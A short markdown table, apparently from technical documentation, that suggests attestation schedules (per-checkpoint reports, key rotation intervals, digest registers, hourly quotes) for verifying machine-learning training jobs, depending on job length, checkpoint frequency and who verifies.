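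| Job length | Checkpoints | Who verifies, and when | Runtime registers | Suggested schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a day | A few dozen | Anyone, at any time | Either | A report per checkpoint |
| Weeks | Hourly | An outsider, years later | No | A report per checkpoint |
| Weeks | Hourly | An outsider, years later | Yes | A report per checkpoint, with each script, data file and checkpoint digest in a register |
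| Weeks | Hourly, on a host that often refuses requests | The customer, during the job | Either | A new key every 4 to 24 hours |
| Weeks | Every few seconds, or thousands of shards an hour | The customer or an outsider | No | A key signature on each item, a tree over them in an hourly report, and a new key each hour |
| Weeks | Every few seconds, or thousands of shards an hour | The customer or an outsider | Yes | Each digest in a register, with an hourly quote |
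| Weeks or months | Many, with only a few for release | Users of the released model, after the job | Either | A new key each day, plus a report for each release candidate |
| Months | Any number | A blockchain program that charges for each check, during the job | Either | A new key at each renewal, as often as the fees allow |
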